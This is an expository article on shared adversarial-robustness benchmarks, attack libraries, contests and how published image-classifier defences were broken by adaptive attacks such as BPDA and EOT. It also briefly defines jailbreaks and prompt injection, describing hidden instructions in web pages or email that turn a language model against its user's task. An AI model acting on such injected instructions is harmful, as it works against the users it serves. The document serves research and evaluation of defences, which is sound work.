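# Shared robustness benchmarks and hubs for adversarial defence: what they offer and how they go stale

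## What a shared robustness benchmark measures

A robustness benchmark is a common test of how well machine-learning models withstand inputs deliberately altered to make them fail. Without one, each team that builds defences picks its own attacks, limits on the attacker and test data, which makes published scores hard to compare. The field developed around image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and most of its vocabulary comes from that work. Researchers later asked the same questions about language models, but some of the definitions fit those models less well.

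### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*) took a photograph of a panda and added a pattern too faint for a person to notice. GoogLeNet, a classifier for the large ImageNet photograph collection, then changed its label to "gibbon", with high confidence (OpenAI, 2017, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*).

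The pattern came from one calculation. For every colour value in the picture, the gradient of the classifier's error shows whether raising or lowering that value makes the error larger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved every value by the same tiny step in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's parameters, *J* the cost that training minimises and *ε* the size of the step. They explain that so small a step suffices because its effects add up across the inputs. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the output shifts by *εmn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than *ε*.

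To test a defence, researchers need to define "slightly". They do this in a threat model, which states what attackers may change, what they know and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming a white-box attacker, on the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse.

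For images, the usual limit on an attacker's capabilities is a cap on the size of the perturbation *δ*, the difference between the altered image and the original. One of the two main measures of size is the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales these to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value at once by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

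The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so limiting it caps the overall change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses an l2 limit of 0.5 alongside the per-value limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. An l2 limit of 0.5 allows an attacker to move every value by a little over 2 of the 255 steps in its range, or a single value by 127. Each limit allows images that the other forbids, so a score under one is weak evidence of robustness under the other.

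The people who set these limits aim to keep them small enough that the true label cannot change. Carlini and colleagues point out that at an l-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. They concede that real attackers rarely keep to such limits, but argue that a model which fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing is therefore necessary for robustness under those conditions, but not sufficient.

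### Robust accuracy and its bounds

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a classifier still gets right under every change the threat model allows. For *n* test images *xᵢ* with labels *yᵢ*, a classifier *f* that returns a label, and a set *Δ* of permitted perturbations:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

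The bracket equals 1 when the predicted label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the minimum is 0 if any permitted perturbation produces a wrong label. Robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy because leaving the image unchanged is also permitted.

Nobody can compute that minimum exactly for most networks of practical interest. There are too many permitted images to try them all. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, which gives up to roughly 10^3780 images around one photograph. Exact solvers exploit the network's structure instead, but the problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a manageable time as the problem grows. Reluplex, an early solver, could need several hours for one example on a network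 of 300 neurons, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019).

Solvers have improved a great deal since, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. One of the competition's test sets uses vision transformers, image models with a more complicated structure. Its designers cut the networks down to two and three layers and limited perturbations to 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

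Benchmarks therefore rely on attacks, which search for a harmful *δ*. If an attack finds one, the classifier is not robust on that image, and anyone can check this by running the altered image through it. If the attack finds none, either no harmful *δ* exists within the limit or the search missed it. The images that survive an attack are the truly robust ones plus the attack's misses, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

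A certificate is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the label of a given image. Counting only the images with a proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which can be far below the upper bound. For one CIFAR network at 2/255, *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) gives a verified accuracy of 54.5% and an upper bound of 65.0%. An older verifier gave 47.5% on the same network. The network's robustness hadn't changed, so the seven-point gain came from better proofs.

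Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound, and a weak attack sets that bound too high, making the defence look stronger than it is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with ordinary testing, where a random sample of test images gives an unbiased estimate. The error from a weak attack always favours the defence, and adding test images does not remove it. The paper's retests show how large the error can be. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image with a generative model before classification, had 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its original type of evaluation, but a stronger attack at the same 8/255 limit brought it below 10%. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, scored only 47% at first but did not drop comparably, so the weak attack had ranked the two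 defences in the wrong order.

The cause is often gradient masking (also called obfuscated gradients), where a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the model more robust. OpenAI's post gives the example of a classifier changed to report only the most likely class instead of probabilities. A tiny change to the image then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker how to alter the image, but every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it. The attacker can train a substitute model that does have gradients, attack that, and use the resulting images against the original classifier.

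A static attack, meaning a fixed attack or list of attack inputs chosen without regard to the defence under test, is especially easy to defeat. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". This is a difficulty for any shared benchmark, because a benchmark is easiest to run when its procedure is the same for every defence.

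### Combining several attacks

Most benchmarks run more than one attack, and the way they combine the results affects the score. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right. Attack A breaks 30 of the 90 and attack B breaks 25, with 15 images in common. Together they break 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 images, which leaves 50 classified correctly, so the worst-case robust accuracy over the two attacks is 50%.

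Averaging over the attacks overstates robustness. The classifier keeps 60% accuracy under A and 65% under B, for a mean of 62.5%. Even the 60% under A alone is ten points too high, because B breaks ten images that A misses, and an attacker who has both will use whichever works on each image. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging over images.

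Averaging also rewards padding. Add an attack C that breaks only five images, all of them among A's thirty, and the mean rises to 70% while the worst case stays at 50%. (The worst case is itself still an upper bound, since some fourth attack might break more.)

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, examined a platform that made this mistake by scoring defences on their average over many attacks and several threat models. He explained that a score of 60% meant an attacker would fail 60% of the time if they chose a threat model at random and then one of the available attacks at random, which no real attacker would do.

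### Attack success rate, and the trouble with text

Many papers report attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. This is the complement of robust accuracy only if images the classifier got wrong without an attack also count as successes. In the example above, the two attacks together break 40 of the 90 images that the classifier had right, a success rate of 44%. Including the ten images it had already got wrong would raise the rate to 50 out of 100, or 50%.

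Carlini found a worse case in DEEPSEC, where one attack's success rate was 39%, measured on 134 images, and another's was 16.3%, measured on 1,000. The attack with the lower rate had therefore succeeded on more images, 163 compared with about 52.

Benchmarks for language models usually measure attack success rate, and most of the research covers two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and that turns the model against its user's task, so the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker.

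When a model outputs a class label, a benchmark can check whether an attack succeeded by comparing that label with the correct one. Success is harder to determine for text. If a tester asks for instructions that a model ought to withhold, the model may refuse and then supply half the steps, agree but supply steps that would never work, or repeat only what is in any encyclopaedia. Careful readers will disagree about which of these count as successful attacks. A benchmark for text therefore needs a judge, the program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, and judges make mistakes in both directions. This weakens the upper-bound argument. Anyone can confirm that an image was misclassified, but whether a jailbreak counts as successful depends on the judge, and a lenient or harsh judge can move the score either way.

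Prompt injection is sometimes easier to score, because the attacker's goal can be an action. If hidden text instructs an email assistant to forward a message to a certain address, an evaluator can check the log to see whether the assistant forwarded it.

The attacker's limits are also harder to state for text. Carlini and colleagues note that language inputs are discrete, while image values are nearly continuous, and a jailbreak need not resemble any innocent original, so a cap like 8/255 has no obvious counterpart. A threat model for text can limit which parts of the input the attacker writes, how many queries they can make and how much effort they put into them. The number of tries alone can decide the result. If each attempt independently has a one in ten chance of working, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time.

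### Five kinds of shared resource, and how they age

Researchers share the means of making these measurements in five main forms. An attack library, such as CleverHans or Foolbox, packages published attacks as code that anyone can run against their own model. A model zoo is a public collection of trained models that load through one interface, so the inventor of a new attack can try it on many defences without rebuilding them. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores under a common procedure. A register of claims lists published defences with their threat models, claimed robustness and any later analyses by other people. A contest invites entries under common rules up to a deadline, and often pits attackers directly against defenders.

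All of these lose value over time, in four ways. One is saturation, when scores are so close to their limit that a benchmark no longer separates good entries from better ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of language-model benchmarks, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, they call it stagnation, which better models may later end. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because the ceiling is rarely known, and Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for it.

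A benchmark's attacks can also fall behind stronger ones developed elsewhere. The old scores are still valid upper bounds on robustness, but they are looser than they need to be. This is one form of staleness, which means that a benchmark's attacks, entries or threat model no longer represent current ones. Staleness is independent of saturation, so a stale leaderboard may still show a wide, healthy-looking spread of scores.

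Entrants may tune their models to the benchmark's attacks, deliberately or not. The models then improve against those attacks but not others, so scores rise faster than robustness does. Researchers can also fit attacks too closely to particular defences. Croce and colleagues observed that researchers kept trying new attacks on the same two public defences, and suspected that some attacks were already better suited to those two than to defences in general.

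Finally, maintainers stop adding new defences and attacks, but the page stays online and looks much as it did when it was current. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) points out that some benchmarks have no developers left to announce their retirement. It proposes that outside bodies, such as government agencies or industry groups, publish lists of benchmarks that people should no longer use.

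## Attack libraries, contests and public challenges (2016 to 2019)

### Shared attack code

CleverHans, one of the first attack libraries, provides reference versions of eleven attacks so that different teams can run the same code. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) explain why this is needed in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. When each team writes its own attack code, a defence can score well either because the model is robust or because the attack was badly implemented, and readers cannot tell which.

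Several of the eleven build on the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The basic iterative method repeats it in smaller steps of size *α*, and after each step clips the image back to within *ε* of the original:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the same procedure from a random starting point within the limit. Attackers often restart it from many such points, because a search that fails from one may succeed from another.

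Papernot and colleagues also made rules for comparing scores over time. If fixing a bug changes any benchmark result, the next release gets a new major version number, and researchers should compare only scores from the same major version. They should also report the attacks and settings they used. The library includes no test data, so each team still has to prepare its own images.

A correctly coded attack can still be weak, so the report goes too far in claiming that CleverHans users can be sure a high accuracy means a robust model.

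*Foolbox* (2017) introduced a library built around a different measure, the smallest perturbation that makes a model fail. A researcher who has this figure for every image can calculate robust accuracy at any perturbation limit by counting the images whose figure exceeds the limit. This too is an upper bound, because an attack may miss the smallest perturbation. The library worked with six deep-learning frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow.

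*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents IBM's library, which had a wider scope. The library accepts models other than neural networks, such as XGBoost's decision trees, and lets users combine defences, such as adversarial training with a detector for suspicious inputs. It also covers poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data instead of the input. A poisoning survey, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), found more poisoning attacks and defences in IBM's toolbox than in any other library.

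### The NeurIPS contests of 2017 and 2018

Researchers who test their own defence with an attack library still choose and run the attacks themselves, and they want the defence to succeed. For the 2017 meeting of NeurIPS (then called NIPS), a large machine-learning conference, Google Brain organised a contest between independent teams. It had one track for defences, one for attacks that cause any wrong label, and one for targeted attacks, which must cause a particular wrong label.

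*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers collected 5,000 new photographs and kept them secret. For each batch of 100, they drew a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the change to each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. They ran every attack, trimmed any change that exceeded the limit, and gave all the resulting images to every defence. An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, and a defence earned a point for each image it classified correctly. Attacks could not query the defences, so they had to produce images likely to fool unknown models.

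TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes its attack, which adds a running total of past gradients to the basic iterative method to steady the direction of the search. For the untargeted track, the team ran the attack against eight known models at once, since an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool an unknown one. The attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for FGSM, the best baseline.

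The team defended with a denoiser, a network that estimates the adversarial pattern and subtracts it from the image before classification. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained one denoiser for each of four classifiers, on images from 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the classifiers' outputs.

The official ranking used each defence's average accuracy over all attacks. After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated its accuracy under whichever single attack hurt it most:

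| Place | Defence | Average over attacks | Under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The entry in 24th place had the best worst-case score, 53.6%. Even that is probably too high, because the organisers took the worst attack for the whole image set rather than for each image. Including targeted attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues call much weaker, also raised the averages, just as padding raised the average in the earlier example.

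The baseline, a model from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), was released publicly after the first round. Entrants could then compute white-box attacks on it, which may explain the 1.9%. Secrecy protected the other defences. Kurakin and colleagues note that defences which clean up the image, as TSAIL's did, can work against attackers who don't know about them but have failed against those who do.

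Entries closed on 1 October 2017, and the ranking covers only the attacks that existed by then. In March 2018, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reported a new attack on the top three defences and three baseline models. It succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the contest's winning attack. The official table does not include this result. Organisers can hold another contest, such as *CAAD 2018* (2018), which had the same three tracks and time limit, but that produces a second table with its own closing date.

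The second NeurIPS contest, in 2018, let attacks adapt to each defence. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, explain that resisting generic attack images is much easier than resisting an attack aimed at one particular model. They allowed each attack up to 1,000 queries per image, with only the model's final decision in reply. They also dropped the fixed limit and scored each model *m* by the size of the perturbations needed to fool it:

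$$\mathrm{score}(m)=\operatorname*{median}_{s\in S}\ \min_{a\in A_5}\ \lVert s-\hat{s}_a(s,m)\rVert_2$$

Here *S* is the set of test images, *A₅* the five best attacks and *ŝₐ* the altered image that attack *a* finds. An image that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as zero, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track* (2018). The minimum scores each image by the most effective attack on it, which corrects the main fault of the 2017 scoring. But because the final score is a median, a model could fail under tiny changes on 40% of the images and still score well.

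A team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University won the defence and targeted-attack tracks, and the team JeromeR won the untargeted one. The winning defence used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that rewards correct answers on the original images and penalises any difference between the model's outputs on an original and its altered copy. Brendel and colleagues later tested the three best defences with white-box attacks and found that the large gains over the baselines under the contest's rules carried over only "to a small extent".

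Testing every attack against every defence also takes a lot of computing. Brendel and colleagues calculated that testing 100 attacks against 100 models on 200 images would take up to 925 days on one graphics processor. They cut this to at most 82 days by running several small rounds and eliminating the weaker half of the entries after each. Amazon still had to contribute computing worth $65,000.

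### The Madry challenges

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) took the opposite approach in *MNIST challenge* and invited attacks on a single defence. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images, and the leaderboard ranked attacks by the network's accuracy on those copies, lowest first.

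At first the organisers published the training code but kept the network's parameters secret. They also published a hash (a short fingerprint) of the parameter file, so that anyone could later check that they had not swapped the network. In October 2017 they released the parameters and added a separate leaderboard for white-box attacks.

The same group's *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) used the same format at the usual limit of 8/255, and its results show how much secrecy can affect a score. The secret network kept 63.39% accuracy against PGD examples computed on a public network trained the same way. Once the secret network was released, PGD computed directly on it cut accuracy to 47.04%, and by late August 2018 the best attack had cut it to 44.71%.

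On MNIST, a single run of PGD with 100 steps left the model with 92.52% accuracy. Restarting it 50 times lowered that to 89.62%, so almost three points depended on how much computing the attacker used. Nearly four years of new attacks then lowered accuracy by only another 1.62 points. The last attack to top the leaderboard, from August 2021, left 88.00%, and the next two in the ranking left 88.04% and 88.06%.

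Those gaps of 0.04 and 0.02 points amount to four and two images out of 10,000. Suppose the leader broke every image that the runner-up broke, plus four more. Two equally good attacks that differed on four images would still produce a split this uneven one time in eight. The order at the top is therefore almost no evidence of which attack is better.

This looks like saturation, although the scores can't fall below the network's true robust accuracy, which nobody knew. The scores alone would also fit a group of similar attacks that all miss the same images. But Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradients, left accuracy at 88.25%. Such different methods are less likely to miss the same images, so the true robust accuracy is probably not far below 88%.

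A leaderboard with one fixed model also encourages overfitting. Once the parameters were public, entrants could try any number of settings on the same images that determined their score. One entry from January 2019 merged several settings of an attack already on the board and improved on it by 0.23 points. Such a gain may carry over to other models or may come from quirks of this one, and only running the attack on other models can show which. Croce and colleagues raised this suspicion about two public defences, one of which was Madry and colleagues' models.

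Madry and colleagues hoped that inventors of other defences would set up similar challenges. Their own leaderboards compared attacks, so a researcher with a new defence had nowhere to enter it.

### DEEPSEC

In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform meant to compare many attacks and defences, at a leading security conference. Carlini called its goals laudable but its results "fundamentally flawed", objecting, among other things, to its averaging over attacks.

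A more basic problem was that DEEPSEC created adversarial images on an undefended model and then showed the same images to each defended one, so it never attacked the defences themselves. An attacker who works this way neither uses the defence's parameters nor queries it, yet Ling and colleagues described the test as white-box. Carlini compared the method to judging one cipher by an attack built to break another.

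The code was faulty as well. Ling and colleagues had rewritten the attacks to fit their platform, and reported that FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at a perturbation limit of 0.3. Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. For another attack, DEEPSEC's version reached 76% and the CleverHans version 95%. CleverHans already had correct code for all the attacks Carlini examined, but Ling and colleagues had neither used it nor checked their own against it. They also reported no error bars. When Carlini ran their FGSM code 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, enough to make many of the published comparisons meaningless.

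DEEPSEC's version of Madry and colleagues' adversarial training also differed from the original. It used a smaller network, mixed in unaltered images and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. A weaker form of adversarial training then outperformed it, contrary to earlier results.

DEEPSEC's threat models did not match the defences' training either. Madry and colleagues designed their CIFAR-10 defence for changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.031) per pixel value. DEEPSEC tested it at 0.1 and 0.2, roughly three and six times as much, and under other measures of size for which they had claimed no robustness. On MNIST the limits went up to 0.6, more than an attacker needs to turn any picture solid grey. An attacker allowed changes of 0.6 did worse than one allowed 0.2, which should have served as a warning, because every change within the smaller limit is also within the larger.

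Carlini advised researchers not to test defences with DEEPSEC until someone had checked all of its code. He accepted its results only as evidence of how well attack images transfer from undefended models to defended ones.

### What was still missing

In 2019, none of these tools showed which defence was best. Croce and colleagues point out that the libraries included a few basic defences but not the latest trained models. The register robust-ml.org listed newer defences, but it relied on volunteers to test them, and they did so too rarely.

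Researchers had also not agreed on a standard attack. The libraries offered a choice of attacks and left the settings to the user, and the MNIST results show that two teams could both report "PGD" results that differed by almost three points on the same network.

The third gap was upkeep. Brendel and colleagues had run a continuous benchmark since August 2017, testing new attacks against submitted models, but most other efforts had an end date or lost momentum. In 2018 Google announced a contest in which attackers could submit any input, with no cap on the size of the change. Google Research said in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that it would open the contest once defenders had clearly beaten a fixed set of warm-up attacks. One team has since claimed to have done so, but the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still describes the organisers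 as checking that claim and preparing to launch the full contest.

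## Published defences that broke, and the rules drawn from them (2017 to 2020)

Readers could not tell from the libraries and contests whether a defence's published robustness figure was right. Between 2017 and 2020, three groups each took a batch of recent defences and checked their figures by hand, designing an attack for every defence. Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the critique of DEEPSEC, worked in all three groups.

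### Ten detectors (2017)

By 2017 several teams had turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on this approach. They had to rebuild seven of the detectors because the developers did not release their code even when asked.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The least informed doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The next knows how the defenders trained the detector and trains a copy on other data. The best informed also has the detector's parameters.

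The basic attack looks for the image *x′* closest to the original *x* that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class *t*:

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'),\qquad \ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

Here *Z(x′)ᵢ* is the classifier's raw score for class *i*. The loss *ℓ* falls as the score for *t* rises relative to the others, and stops falling once *t* leads by *κ*. The constant *c* balances keeping the change small against fooling the classifier, and the attack searches repeatedly for a good value.

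For some of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and the detector together by treating "adversarial" as an extra class, whose score exceeds all the others whenever the detector flags an image. If this combined model assigns an image to the wrong ordinary class, the image has fooled both.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had reported, even against the least informed attacker. One of them, which examines the classifier's inner layers, catches 99% of the images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack it caught 81%, while also rejecting 28% of ordinary images. The best-informed attacker beat all ten. Carlini and Wagner judged that five detectors added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple data.

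One detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the training set to those that vary least. Its inventors had noticed that adversarial images contain more of the last patterns than ordinary images do. Carlini and Wagner saw the same on MNIST and traced it to the pixels at the edge of a digit, which are almost always exactly zero. Attacks change those pixels, and this increases the last patterns. Attackers can avoid detection by leaving those patterns unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, so it was a quirk of MNIST rather than a property of adversarial examples.

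The strongest detector runs the classifier many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. It caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 images made by an attacker who didn't know about it. It still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first tailored an attack to it, using the extra class. They traced the failure to the attack itself, which calculated the variation from the classifier's probabilities. These range over several orders of magnitude, so no value of *c* worked.

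They then averaged the loss over several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of neurons switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. The changes on CIFAR-10 had to be five times as large as without the detector but were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after their first attempt, they would have greatly overrated it.

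### Three sources of gradient masking (2018)

By 2018 most researchers tested new defences against iterative attacks such as PGD, and some defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without proving it, and seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues reported breaking six of those seven completely and one partially, each within the threat model stated in its paper.

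They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes inevitable, as opposed to masking that a network learns in training. They found three sources of it, and each requires a different attack.

**Shattered gradients.** Some defences include a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or one whose calculation is numerically unstable. The gradient is then missing or wrong. Athalye and colleagues' answer is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get its output, but calculates the gradient as if a smooth function stood in place of the troublesome step. Many defences clean up the image with a function *g* before passing it to the classifier *f*. Since *g(x)* closely resembles *x*, the attacker can treat the cleaning step as if it did nothing:

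$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that the attacker must still run the real defence on the forward pass. When they used the smooth stand-in for both passes, the attack worked far less well or not at all.

**Random gradients.** Other defences alter the image or the network at random each time, so a gradient calculated for one random choice may be no use for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random choices *tᵢ* at every step of the attack:

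$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

One of the nine defences randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros. Its inventors' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images the classifier had originally got right, and they dismissed an attack over more random choices as "computationally impossible". But an attacker doesn't need to try every choice, because an image that fools the classifier under a moderate sample of them will usually fool it under the rest. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimises the image over such a sample, brought accuracy down to 0%.

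**Vanishing and exploding gradients.** A defence may pass the image through a network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. The gradient is then a product of many factors and can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. If each of 50 passes halves the gradient, it ends up about 10^15 times smaller. The attacker can avoid differentiating through this loop, *g*, by searching only among images that *g* leaves unchanged. To do this, the attacker writes *x = h(z)*, where *h* is differentiable and *g(h(z)) = h(z)*, and searches over *z*.

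Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. They first found adversarial images among those the network can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual version finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors made the attack fail. They then used BPDA, which partially broke the defence, succeeding on 45% of the images.

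### One defence from claim to measurement

Thermometer encoding, another of the nine, fell far short of its claim. The defence replaces each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds. The inventors wanted to stop the network from responding almost linearly to small changes, a tendency that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But most small changes to a colour value cross no threshold, so the code stays the same and the gradient is zero.

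Since ordinary PGD cannot work on such a code, the inventors wrote their own attack for it and used that attack in adversarial training. They reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of about 0.031 on the change to each colour value. But in their own results, adversarial images made on a different, adversarially trained network cut the defended model's accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attack without access to the defended model had done better than one with full access.

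Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA, replacing each abrupt threshold with a gradual ramp when they calculated the gradient. They reproduced the 80% accuracy with the inventors' attack, then cut it to 30% with their own. A model with adversarial training but no encoding kept 47% under their attacks, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker. They explain that the encoded model had trained against a weak attack and never learned to withstand a strong one. Without adversarial training, the encoded model's accuracy fell from the 50% its inventors reported to 0%.

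The two defences without gradient masking were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either. One was that of Madry and colleagues. The team behind the other had tested it with a strong attack and reported only 16% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.015, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. The inventors of thermometer encoding claimed 50% at twice that limit without adversarial training, but it kept only 1% at 0.015. A ranking based on published claims would have wrongly placed thermometer encoding above the second defence, penalising the team that had tested its work properly.

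### Why inventors miss these failures

Carlini and colleagues discuss the causes in their 2019 guidance. Researchers who have worked hard on a defence run the standard attacks against it and conclude that it works when the attacks fail, even though an attack can also fail because of a bug or a badly chosen setting. People who want to break the defence would look for such mistakes, as Carlini and Wagner did with the random detector, but those who built the defence have less reason to. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence once it is finished.

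Inventors also tune their defences against the attacks they test with. Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, a forerunner of the guidance, points out that there are often thousands of ways to subtly break any fixed attack. Suppose a team tries twenty versions of a defence, none more robust than the others, and keeps the one that scores best against PGD. The team will probably pick the version that happens to disrupt PGD the most.

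Adversarial training carries a similar risk, since a model can learn to mask its gradients from the attack it trains on. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise against testing only with that attack, even if it is the strongest one known. They also warn that testers learn little by adding a nearly identical attack, such as the basic iterative method alongside PGD.

### The 2019 checklist

Much of the guidance is a checklist, and many of its checks compare two attacks when the tester already knows which should be stronger. For example, a white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one. If it does, the white-box attack is faulty, and the tester can tell this without knowing the model's true robustness.

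| Check | Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Run a black-box attack as well as a white-box one | The black-box attack breaks images that the white-box attack misses | Gradient masking |
| Compare a one-step attack with an iterative one | The one-step attack does better | The iterative attack gets stuck or has a bug |
| Raise the perturbation limit | Attack success falls, or accuracy stays above guessing even at very high limits | The attack is faulty |
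| Double the number of steps | Attack success rises | The attack stopped too early |
| Try at least 10,000 random changes per image | Random search finds adversarial examples that the main attack missed | The main attack needs improving |
| Fix a randomised defence to one random choice | The attack still fails | The attack has a fault unrelated to the randomness |
| Remove the parts of the defence meant to provide security | The model still looks robust | Something else is obstructing the attack |

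Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because the averages can look right even when the weaker attack breaks many images that the stronger one doesn't. They also ask authors to state a precise threat model, report clean accuracy, and release the code and trained model. Missing code seriously hinders outside checks. According to the guidance, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.

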